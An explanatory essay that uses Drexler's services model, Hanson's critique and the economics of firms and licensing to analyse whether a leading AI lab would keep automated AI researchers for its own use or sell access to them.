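# Will automated AI researchers be kept inside the leading lab or sold to everyone?

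## What does it mean to keep an automated AI researcher or to sell it?

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems write code for experiments, monitor the runs, find faults and help interpret the results. An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can carry out AI research tasks, from well-defined jobs under human direction to whole projects. A company that has one can use it to develop its own models, sell the system's work to other firms, or do both.

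Suppose a lab (a company that develops advanced AI) has a system about as good at research as its own staff, and enough computers to run 100,000 copies at once. It could set all of them to work on its next model, or it could rent a hundred each to a thousand firms. A chip designer might have its hundred look for faster ways to run models, a hospital group might have its hundred train a system that reads scans, and a rival lab, if the owner is willing to rent to it, might have its hundred work on a competing model. The software is the same in both cases, but keeping and renting differ in whose problems the copies work on and who owns what they find.

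Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it too. A research service is automated research capability sold to outsiders as access to a model, a finished product or commissioned work. The choice matters most at the leading lab, the company whose best system, released or not, is ahead of every other company's.

### How much of a researcher

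*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research roughly into the work of research scientists and research engineers. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve resources. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and assemble data. A system can be strong at the engineering and weak at the science.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, distinguishes two levels of research automation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says it has reached that level and aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system able to set its own research questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating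 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses a looser definition, which covers any system that contributes meaningfully to the development of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The paper contrasts this with an earlier, stricter definition that requires a system able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company.

How much a buyer can do with automated researchers depends on how capable they are. A firm that rents a hundred automated interns still needs people who know which experiments are worth running, and such people are scarce outside a few labs. If the firm rents full researchers instead, it may not need those people.

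### Why copies are unlike new staff

A lab that wants another excellent human researcher has to find one, outbid its rivals and wait while the newcomer learns how things work. The next hire may be worse. With an AI system, the lab pays for the expertise once, in training. After that, an extra copy needs only compute, which is computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. The lab also needs compute to train models and run experiments.

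Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made a rough estimate in October 2025 of how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support. It estimated that the company's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), then divided that by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. It estimated this second number in two ways, from the speed of human thought and from the tokens a model used on software tasks that people had been timed on. The middle estimate was 7 million workers, compared with something like 10,000 employees at all the frontier labs together. The 90% range was 400,000 to around 300 million, and the estimate applied only to tasks that the models of the time could do.

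So 100,000 copies is a realistic number. Running them would have taken about 1.4% of the capacity that OpenAI used to run models on the middle estimate, and a quarter on the lowest, though a system good enough to do research unaided might need far more computation per task. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

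Copies also have the same level of skill. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that copies its best engineer a million times, along with the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge. The company also copies whole teams that have worked well together and pools what all the copies learn. Patel calls the essay speculative and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right, but the part about copying involves little speculation because a trained model is a file. A copy also won't resign and take its knowledge to a competitor, although someone could steal the file.

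A lab can also move its copies to a different field overnight, whereas a human chemist can't retrain as a chip designer in a few days. OpenAI's report gives a small example of how quickly chips can be reassigned. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, one of its models, for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allotted to one kind of training and experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models. Chips that run copies of a researcher should be at least as easy to reassign as those used for training and experiments. A lab that rents out its 100,000 copies can therefore take them back if its contracts allow, which a company generally can't do with staff who have left.

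100,000 copies of an automated researcher may not do 100,000 times the research of one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories doing the same thing make twice as many goods, while two research teams doing the same thing may produce only one idea between them. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once, so a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. Identical researchers are presumably more likely to duplicate work than a varied group of people, since they will tend to have the same hunches and blind spots. A single owner can divide the work among its copies, which a thousand customers can't do if they keep their projects secret from one another, although they may bring a wider range of problems. The copies also need compute to run experiments as well as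 to think, and a firm that rents researchers without compute for experiments will get many proposals but few results.

### Between the poles

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run, alter and copy the model. Weights are closed when the developer keeps them secret and open when it publishes them for download. With API (application programming interface) access, customers pay to have their software send requests to the model over the internet and get answers back, while the developer keeps the weights.

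*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing an AI system into six levels, from systems whose existence is secret to those with every component published. The range is slightly different for an automated researcher, because who the customers are matters as much as the technical form of access.

| Arrangement | Who can use the researcher | What the lab still controls |
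|---|---|---|
| Exclusive internal use | The lab alone | Everything |
| Internal use first, release later | The lab alone for a time, then customers | The length of the delay, and the terms afterwards |
| Access for chosen partners | Firms or agencies that the lab selects | Who gets in, for which purposes and for how long |
| Sale to all but competitors | Any customer that is not building rival models | The same, so far as the lab can tell who its customers are |
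| Sale to all | Any customer, rival labs included | Price, speed, usage limits and the power to withdraw the service |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough compute | Almost nothing once others have downloaded the weights |

The plan that the company Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 belongs in the top row of this table. Its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the company would probably keep every system it built along the way inside. GPT-4 belongs in the second row, because OpenAI had it in house for six months before releasing it in 2023. A lab that holds back each new model for six months eventually sells them all, but its own researchers always have a model that its customers lack.

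Competitors are hard to exclude. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords. A customer may also do research on a rival's behalf. Only the option in the last row is irreversible, because a lab can close an account but cannot recall a file that strangers have already copied.

A lab can also fit two rows at once by selling a weaker system than the one it uses. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into the cheaper models that customers get. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Rivals can also distil a model without permission if they can buy enough of its answers, and the interviewee gave this as a reason not to release the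 large model.

Writers disagree about whether "internal deployment" should cover a model that is also sold. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them, and Meta, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), uses it in much the same way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately defines it by the work a model does inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This definition applies even if the public can buy the same model. It better suits the question of keeping or selling, because in 2026 the large labs sell models that they keep using for their own research.

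The copy a lab uses internally is likely to be a better researcher than the one it sells, even if their weights are identical. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes externally deployed systems as having little access to sensitive data or infrastructure. Stix and colleagues suggest that a system inside the lab might read the company's entire code base, use its large computing clusters and change the software that trains its successor. It might also run without some of the restrictions that developers add for the public, which can reduce capability. A rented copy works with what the customer gives it, and few customers have a frontier lab's records of failed experiments.

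### Use, system and knowledge

People who speak of automated research "spreading" may mean the use of the system, the system itself, or the knowledge it produces. Each can spread without the others.

API access lets customers use the system without getting a copy of it. The thousand firms in the example get research done, but the weights never leave the lab's data centres, and if the lab ends the service, the firms keep only the results they have saved. Open weights give others the system itself, but that helps little if nobody can afford to run it. In a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman separates availability from accessibility: a published model may be useless to people without the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed one with a simple interface can reach a mass public. A laboratory in a poor country might therefore get more research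 done with a cheap subscription than with weights it can download for free.

Discoveries can leave a lab even if it keeps every copy of its automated researcher inside. The lab might publish a paper on a training method that the copies discovered, or an employee might take the method to a new job. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that rivals get from a lab's discoveries without paying the full cost of making them. A lab can also publish a model's weights without revealing how it made them, which is why Solaiman treats the model and the components needed to replicate it as separate things to release. When a lab sells an ordinary product that its automated researchers have improved, the buyers benefit from a discovery without learning what it was.

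If the hospital group's hundred copies find a better way to train models, the contract determines whether the group may keep the discovery to itself and whether the lab may learn from the work. A lab with access to its customers' projects could sell the use of its researcher and still gain much of the knowledge it produces. Customers could also use distillation, training their own model on the researcher's outputs to get something close to the original system.

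### What hangs on the choice

Three questions about the distribution of power depend on which of these things spread, and how far. The first is whether a lead compounds. A lead is the distance between first and second place, measured in months or in capability, and it compounds if being ahead makes research faster, which widens the lead further. The second is whether many powers remain. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold comparable AI power and none can dominate. The best-known picture of research automation in a form that many could share is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a 2019 model of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than one agent. The third is whether one project could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow this a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*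 notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

The answer to the question about compounding depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Forethought, a research organisation, models the case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, so that better software means proportionally more research labour. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough labour to bring the next one sooner, and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is below 1, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. A lab that keeps its 100,000 copies for its own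 use is betting partly that *r* is high. If it is, a few months of exclusive use could be worth more than any rent the thousand firms would pay.

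## Why did Drexler's services model expect research automation to be spread out?

Drexler developed the CAIS model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in documents he shared between 2016 and 2018. Writers on the subject then commonly expected very capable AI to be a single agent, a system that pursues goals in the world, and to become capable by rewriting itself. If so, the choice between keeping automated researchers and selling them hardly arises, because one machine does all the research and whoever controls it, if anyone does, has the results. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead described the research as divided among many tools.

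### Research as a set of tasks

Drexler starts from the premise that advances in AI will let people automate or speed up every human task, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that people will be able to automate those gradually too. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

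Some of this had already happened by 2017. Programs were searching for better designs of neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, and for better ways to train them, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. In the talk, Drexler recalls a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, telling him that choosing the settings of a training run, a laborious job in AI development, would require human judgment. DeepMind then published a paper in which software did it better than people.

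The tasks are only loosely connected. A system that designs chips doesn't need to be able to write benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. But a better chip makes training cheaper, and a better training method can produce a better chip-designing system. The tools improve as a group without any one of them rewriting itself, much as a community of researchers advances a field.

The collection includes the service of developing new services. If a hospital group wants a system that reads scans, the development service identifies the group's needs, proposes designs, trains and tests a system, then monitors how it performs in use. The scan reader that the hospital gets contains none of the systems used to build it. Drexler sees general intelligence as this open-ended ability to supply new services, and no single system has to have all of it.

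### A service need not have a price

Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be another program. Software engineers use the word in the same way. When a photo app calls a separate program to recognise a face, it uses a service, even if both programs run on the same phone and nobody pays. The argument about improvement holds whether or not anyone pays for the service.

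Drexler comes close to describing a market when he notes that cloud-computing companies promote "AI as a service" to other companies. He also observes that, at the time, many independent groups in companies and universities were doing the leading research. He expects the capacity for AI research to be distributed widely, beyond any "box". The box comes from an older thought experiment in which people try to confine a superhuman AI to an isolated computer. Drexler finds it hard to imagine one box holding more AI capability than the world outside, because the technologies and their uses are too varied for a single general-purpose system to contain a world-class research process.

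That claim is about systems, not companies. A company with ten data centres full of different research tools isn't a box in Drexler's sense. He also expects competitive work to require access to large-scale computing, which limits who can take part.

In a section about a page long on ownership, Drexler writes that research automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. He thinks continued automation will probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If progress accelerates steeply and the tools driving it are proprietary, wide gaps could open between competing groups, leaving a leader with strong capabilities. Elsewhere he accepts that applying AI to AI research could put the first-placed contender far ahead of the second and give it a decisive strategic advantage. The report therefore briefly describes how a lead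 could compound, though readers often take its services model as the opposite of that idea.

Drexler thought that other powerful actors would probably be around. After the 2018 talk, someone asked whether a state could use superintelligent services to take over the world. Drexler answered "maybe so", but called it very risky when others would presumably have a comparable level of technology. His assessment of the risk depends largely on that assumption. If the leading lab keeps its automated researchers to itself and *r* is high, the others may not have comparable technology, and Drexler gave no separate reason in the talk to think that they would.

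### One company could run all of it

The lab in the earlier example, with 100,000 copies of an automated researcher, could set 40,000 to work on training methods, 30,000 on faster code for its chips, 20,000 on data and 10,000 on tests. Each group could request work from the others through fixed interfaces, with one service assigning jobs and another building new tools when a group lacked one. The lab would then have every element of Drexler's model, including the service that makes new services, without anything leaving the company. The tasks would depend on each other in the same way if each group were a separate firm and each interface a contract.

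Drexler makes the same point more abstractly when he says that how centralised the organisations are and how the tasks fit together are "only loosely coupled". He adds that policymakers might prefer centralised capabilities because they are easier to control from one place, or might prefer to divide complementary capabilities among organisations because this could make the organisations depend on one another and open their work to one another's inspection.

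Another of his arguments favours a single developer. A manufacturer of self-driving cars pools what all its cars encounter, trains one improved system and sends it back to every car. Together, N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the cost of training per car also falls to 1/N. A thousand cars on the road around the clock collect a year of driving in under nine hours. Automated researchers would gain in the same way if they pooled their failed experiments.

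But pooling doesn't favour keeping AI researchers inside the lab. Tesla, the carmaker in Drexler's example, has so much driving data because it sold the cars. Similarly, if a lab is allowed to learn from its customers' projects, each copy it rents out adds to the experience it gets from its own problems. The argument therefore points towards one developer with many customers, at least where customers will let the developer see their work. Firms that do secret research may well refuse.

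### Hanson on two kinds of lump

The economist Robin Hanson gave the model a more commercial reading in a 2019 essay, *How Lumpy AI Services?* In Hanson's summary, splitting powerful AI into many narrow services makes it less dangerous, and these services are, in his own phrase, "often supplied by separate firms". He traces the vision to a 1988 proposal by Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller for "agoric computing", a market within a computing system whose modules would have separate resources and property rights. Drexler's 2019 argument doesn't rely on such a market.

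Hanson more usefully separates two things that could concentrate AI in a few hands, lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do a large set of them much more efficiently than several systems could. Innovation is lumpy if much of the progress comes from a few big advances instead of many small ones. Drexler argues that tasks aren't very lumpy. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, as part of a wider case that one project is unlikely to suddenly outpace the world.

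If tasks are lumpy but innovation isn't, a few very broad systems perform most tasks. Their owners are probably large companies, but rivals can keep up because nobody makes a sudden leap. If innovation is lumpy, a company that finds a much better training method can jump ahead of everyone, even if tasks aren't lumpy and its product consists of many separate modules. Drexler's modular design doesn't prevent this, since the company can use the new method to improve every module before anyone else learns of it.

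Even if neither is lumpy, one firm might own many small services. Economists call this the "make versus buy" question. *How Lumpy AI Services?* says a firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its core choices, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson gives this as one reason Marx was wrong to predict that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry.

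AI research looks like a mixed case by this test. A contract to speed up a piece of chip code is easy to write because both sides can time the result. The search for the lab's next training method is harder to contract out, because it is tied to the lab's most important decisions and nobody can specify the result in advance. If the test is a good guide, routine parts of research will move to outside suppliers more readily than the parts that determine which lab leads.

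Hanson also quotes critics who doubted that tasks would stay separate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to arrive first because structured approaches tend to need less compute. But he expected a single agent trained as a whole to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic said that if many services need similar abilities, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need more. He thought newcomers to software overestimate how easy it is to build large unstructured programs, and that newcomers to economics make a similar mistake about huge firms.

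### What foundation models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Such a model learns from enormous quantities of text and can then write new text. Large language models are the main example of foundation models, general models that developers train once at great expense and adapt cheaply to many tasks. One way to adapt them is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on narrower material.

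An example with invented numbers shows the effect on ownership. Suppose the economy has 1,000 tasks to automate, each needing a separate system, and each system costs $100 million to train. The total is $100 billion, but many firms could afford one system, so there might be hundreds of owners. Now suppose instead that a general model costs $10 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task. The total falls to $11 billion, but only a few companies can raise the first $10 billion. The others must buy from them or wait for someone to publish the weights of a good enough model.

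The abilities that the tasks share, such as reading, reasoning and writing code, turned out to be a large lump, in Hanson's terms. The critic who expected services with similar abilities to merge was right on this point. Foundation models can also make progress lumpier for the services built on them, because one better model improves many of them at once.

A 2023 essay, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, started an argument over how much of the model had been overturned. One commenter wrote that Drexler had depicted a world of AI services which people could combine like tools, software and businesses, but that the field had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". The essay's author agreed that it counted against Drexler that every instance of ChatGPT was a copy of the same thing, but replied that general models could still fill specialised roles, just as human labour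 is still divided even though human assistants can be very versatile. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was still a bounded service that did what a user asked and stopped.

The two mainly disagreed about whether copies of one model would act as a single agent, and were closer on ownership. The commenter agreed that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast, but saw this happening only among smaller models, such as the offshoots of Llama, whose weights Meta had released. The author's comparison with human assistants doesn't settle the ownership question, because human assistants work for many employers only because each can change jobs, while a thousand specialised versions of a closed model all depend on one company's permission.

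### Drexler after large language models

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and judged that its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, though the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers were adapting general models to particular jobs to make them cheaper and more reliable. He also conceded that broad ability in a single system significantly weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build. His review skipped a block of twelve sections, including those on how widely research capacity would spread and how centralised it might become.

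Drexler's later essays also leave the question of ownership open. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he sums up his view as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity", which fits a world with one supplier as well as a world with hundreds. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that automation will cut the work of integrating many AI components from years of human effort to months or weeks, so research groups should worry less about what they can build and more about what to build first. Faster integration should help latecomers, who could assemble in weeks what took the leader years. But he also thinks the teams already working on the next advances are best placed to make them, because they learn which designs fit together, and this favors whoever is ahead. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

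Drexler's 2019 model has held up best in its account of how automation proceeds. OpenAI's "research intern" is an example of the piecemeal automation he described, and improvement still comes from a research process with many steps. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also predicted that AI systems would assist researchers, with people gradually dropping out, rather than one network modifying parts of itself during training. Drexler's expectation that different services would run on separately developed systems has fared worst, and it was the reason many owners seemed natural. If the systems were separate and one company refused to sell its chip-design service, another firm could fill the gap and all the other services would carry on. When a thousand services run on a few general models, a handful of companies can withhold nearly all of them at once, unless somebody publishes the weights of a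 model good enough to replace theirs.

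## When does it pay a lab to sell its automated researcher?

A few companies could keep automated researchers to themselves, but they would give up the revenue from selling them. Since the 1930s, economists have studied the similar question of why some work happens inside firms and some goes through markets. Much of their answer concerns what contracts cost to write and who decides the things they leave out. The rest concerns how much a sale helps the seller's competitors.

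### Work that fits in a contract

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using a market costs something. Buyers and sellers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by signing one contract with a worker, who agrees to follow directions within limits. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

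Selling access to a model has low transaction costs, because a lab can publish one price and offer the same terms to everyone. Organising varied work inside the lab is expensive, and Coase expected a firm's costs and mistakes to increase as its activities became more varied. A lab can tell whether a training method works, but it knows much less about which scans a hospital most needs help with. To use copies of the model as well as its customers could, it would have to learn each of their trades. The lab therefore has reason to keep AI research in-house and sell access to the model for other work.

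For the hospital group, a rented researcher is more like an employee than a component. The group can rent a hundred copies for a month and decide each morning what they should do. This partly answers the worry that research is hard to contract out, because the group is buying labour it can direct and doesn't have to specify a result in advance.

AI may also change the costs of organising work inside a firm and of buying it on the market. Coase observed in a footnote that the telephone would make firms larger if it mainly made organising cheaper, and smaller if it mainly made markets cheaper. Automated managers might let a lab run a medical-imaging business, while automated purchasing staff might let a hospital compare ten suppliers every hour. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Regulation can also encourage firms to keep work in-house. A sales tax does this because it doesn't apply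 to work done inside the firm, and safety rules that take effect only when a lab releases a model would do the same.

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, emphasised investments that are worth much less outside one business relationship. If a product is standard, the buyer and seller can each find someone else to trade with. But once one side has spent money that pays off only with this partner, the partner can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

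When a lab rents out automated researchers, the buyer is the one at risk. The lab can use its chips for another customer tomorrow, so it is exposed only if it builds something that no other customer would want. The hospital group, however, may have spent a year connecting its records to one system and training staff to check its work. At renewal, the lab can raise the price by almost as much as it would cost the group to switch suppliers. A buyer that foresees this may use two suppliers, keep its work easy to move, or buy nothing. It could also ask for a long contract with an arbitrator to settle whatever the contract doesn't cover, an arrangement that Williamson places between the market and the firm.

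No contract for research can cover every event, so someone has to decide what to do about the events it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make those decisions. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. A contract for automated researchers might not cover what happens if the lab needs its chips back, or if it trains a much better researcher next month. The lab would decide in those cases, because it owns the weights and usually controls the chips.

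The lab's ability to withdraw the copies affects what the buyer does long before any dispute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital group could spend 10 on preparing its data, which would add 16 to the project's value as long as the copies kept running. Once the group has spent the 10, the lab can threaten to withdraw, and the two might settle on an even split of the 16. The group would then have spent 10 to get 8. If it foresees this, it won't prepare the data, and the lab will lose its share too. The lab could avoid this by promising to reserve capacity until the project ends, or by handing over the weights, which would mean giving up much more control.

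The lab could instead buy the hospital group. But then it could overrule the group's managers at any time and couldn't credibly promise not to, so the managers would have less reason to put effort into their own projects. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership has drawbacks as well as benefits, which is why one firm doesn't end up owning everything.

### What a sale gives away

Knowledge is especially awkward to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until it has it, and by then it has no need to pay. Also, "any one purchaser can destroy the monopoly" by copying the information at almost no cost. Without special legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by reserving the information for its own use. Arrow added that this may not be worth much, since the owner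 may be worse than others at exploiting the information.

If copies of a lab's automated researcher find a way to halve the cost of training, the lab would have to reveal a good part of the method to convince a buyer that it works. Renting out the researcher is easier, because a customer can try it for a day on a problem of its own and the lab reveals only the answers. Labs should therefore be more willing to sell their automated researchers' labour than those researchers' best findings about AI.

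A customer, such as a drug company, must also reveal its research problem to get help, and a good research question can be worth as much as the answer. The customer can't judge the quality of the research before paying. Arrow expected buyers in this position to rely on the average value of similar information in the past, which here means the automated researcher's record on tests and earlier projects. That record may not help the customer much if its problem is unusual.

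The economist Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* examines why inventors often fail to profit from inventions that work. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973, but it lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. An invention usually makes money only when combined with what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. The firms that own those assets may take most of the profit if the invention is easy to copy, but if it is hard to copy and the assets are ordinary, the inventor can simply license it.

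For a system that reads scans, the complementary assets include patient records, regulatory approval and doctors' trust. The hospital group has far more of these than the lab. The complementary assets for the next frontier model are large computing clusters, training data and records of failed experiments, and few buyers could match the lab's. The lab can therefore do well by renting out its researcher for medical imaging while keeping its use in AI development to itself. The hospital group is in a stronger position if several labs sell similar researchers than if only one does.

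Teece also describes how petrochemical firms enforce their licences. A licensed plant depends on a catalyst that customers can't learn to make by analysing it. If a customer breaks the contract, the licensor can stop supplying the catalyst and perhaps force the plant to close. Selling access through an API gives a lab similar power as long as the weights stay secret. Unlike a catalyst buyer, however, a lab's customer can use the automated researcher's answers to train a competing model.

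### The licensing rule

*Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) gives a rule for when to sell technology to a potential competitor. The seller gains the licence fee (the revenue effect) but loses profit to the competitor it helps create (the rent dissipation effect). It should sell if the fee minus the costs of arranging the deal is larger than the lost profit.

Whether selling pays a lab depends on how many firms own a version of the technology. The example below applies invented numbers to a simple case of the paper's model. All firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total amount they produce. The seller of a licence collects all the profit the buyer makes with it.

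| Firms in the market | Profit of each firm | Profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 23.04 |

A sole owner makes 36. If it licenses one competitor, it makes 16 itself and collects another 16, so it loses 4 by selling.

Two owners make 16 each. If one of them licenses a newcomer, it makes 9 itself and collects 9 from the newcomer, for a total of 18. It gains 2 because much of the harm falls on the other owner, whose profit drops from 16 to 9. The other owner can then raise its income to 11.52 by licensing another newcomer. Both owners are now worse off than when neither was licensing, but neither can gain by stopping alone. Arora and Fosfuri note that owners in this position have a reason to collude to license less.

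A lab alone at the frontier resembles the sole owner of a technology. When several labs have similar systems, refusing to sell to a start-up gives a lab little protection, because the start-up can buy from another lab. Arora and Fosfuri also find that research laboratories without products license more, since they have no product sales to lose, and that their presence may push other owners to license more. Firms license less when their technologies lead to distinct products, because a licensee then competes mainly with its licensor. In the chemical industry, Arora and Fosfuri observe extensive licensing in petrochemicals, where products are much alike, and little in pharmaceuticals.

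*I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, an empirical analysis of licensing, found that companies that licensed out valuable technology tended to gain market share more slowly and asked for stronger payment terms. This fits the idea that sellers expect a loss and try to cover it, though licensing may not have caused the slower growth.

In the licensing model, a buyer uses the technology to make a product, but a rival lab could use rented researchers to build a better researcher and overtake the seller. The rule leaves out this risk, which might cost the seller much more than one year's profit. But many customers for a general-purpose researcher work in industries where the lab sells nothing, and sales to them cost it little or no profit.

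### Dividing a hundred units of compute

Many labs have to divide their compute between their own research and customers. In another invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute to run copies of its researcher. If it keeps *x* units for its own research, the last of them is worth 20 − 0.2*x*. The lab does its most promising research first, so the first unit is worth almost 20 and the hundredth almost nothing. Each unit rented to customers earns 10.

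The lab should keep units until the last one is worth as much inside the lab as outside it. That happens when 20 − 0.2*x* = 10, so it keeps 50 and sells 50.

If some of the customers are rival labs, and each unit sold reduces the value of the seller's lead by 4, a sale nets 6 instead of 10. The lab then keeps units until the value of keeping one more, 20 − 0.2*x*, falls to 6. This happens at 70 units, so it sells the other 30. If it can exclude only its rivals, and other customers want enough units at the same price, it avoids the loss and keeps 50 again.

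| Situation | Net gain per unit sold | Units kept | Total value to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales don't help rivals | 10 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Each unit sold costs 4 in lost lead | 6 | 70 | 1,090 |
| The lab excludes only its rivals | 10 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Exclusion stops half the loss | 8 | 60 | 1,160 |

Perfect exclusion is worth 160 to this lab, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on checking who its customers are. The lab would keep all 100 units only if each sale reduced the value of its lead by at least 10. If *r* is high, the loss could be that large, and the value of internal research might also fall more slowly than it does in this example.

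### When buyers resell or distil

Excluding a rival only partly works if some customers do research for it. If this resale passes on half of the benefit, the lab keeps 60 units, as the last row of the table shows. The harm from resale grows in proportion to sales, so the lab sells somewhat less.

Distillation works differently because a rival needs only enough answers to train its own model. After that, further sales do little harm. Suppose any sale of the lab's best researcher lets a rival get enough answers, and the resulting copy costs the lab a fixed amount. Selling 50 units is then worth 1,250 minus that amount, while keeping everything is worth 1,000. The lab should therefore sell 50 units if the copy would cost it less than 250, and none if more. A small increase in the danger of distillation could make a lab stop selling its best model altogether.

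The lab could also sell a weaker researcher that rivals gain nothing from copying. If the weaker one earns 7 a unit, the lab keeps 65 units and gets about 1,120 in total. That is better than selling nothing, and better than selling the best researcher if a copy would cost the lab more than about 130. This may be why selling an older or smaller model looks attractive even to a lab that worries a lot about its lead. Limits on use and checks on customers could also make distillation harder, but they make the service worse for honest customers, who may then pay less.

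### Selling rivals a worse service

A lab that can't keep competitors out might serve them badly instead. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells AI through an API and runs its own application, which competes with applications that other developers build on the same API. The company sets the price and the quality of service each developer gets, including speed and features, and consumers then choose between the applications.

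If the company degrades its rivals' service, some of their users move to its own application, but some rivals also stop buying. Giving its own application better service than its rivals get pays when

α × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × ρ × η / *q*

The left side is the gain from winning users, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI, *m* is the company's profit margin on its own application, *S* is its market share and *s* is a typical rival's share. The right side is the API revenue at risk, where *p* is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly entry responds to quality, and *q* is the quality that rivals get. The temptation is greatest when the company has a very profitable application, charges little for access and has rivals who can't easily leave.

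Besanson also estimates the quality gap at several companies, but the estimates don't fit the formula. The paper puts Google's gap at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming 20 rivals, an α of 0.80 and a margin of 0.40. With those numbers, the left-hand side of the formula can't exceed about 0.08 for any market share, and the gap should be smaller still. The trade-off makes sense without these estimates. Besanson reports no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own coding product over competing ones built on its API.

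In a two-period version, the company treats everyone equally until developers have built their products around its service. It then lowers quality to just above the level at which they would leave. This is hold-up again, except that the company lowers quality instead of raising the price. This strategy works less well if developers use software that can send each request to any of several suppliers.

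Another extension covers a lab that withholds its best model from most customers. The gain from withholding it grows with how much better it is than the model on sale, and with the share of customers who can't get it. Besanson applies this to Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners, but notes that such limits can benefit the public if the ability is dangerous. According to the paper, the gain lasts as long as the lab withholds the model, but this assumes a single provider. With several labs, the gain lasts until another lab sells an equally good model.

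*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how open a developer should be with a customer that isn't a competitor. In its two-period model, a developer sets its fee and decides how much to share, from documentation up to downloadable weights, to help the customer adapt its AI model. The customer gets better at adapting that particular AI model by using it. In the second period, another developer offers an alternative, and some of what the first developer shared makes switching easier.

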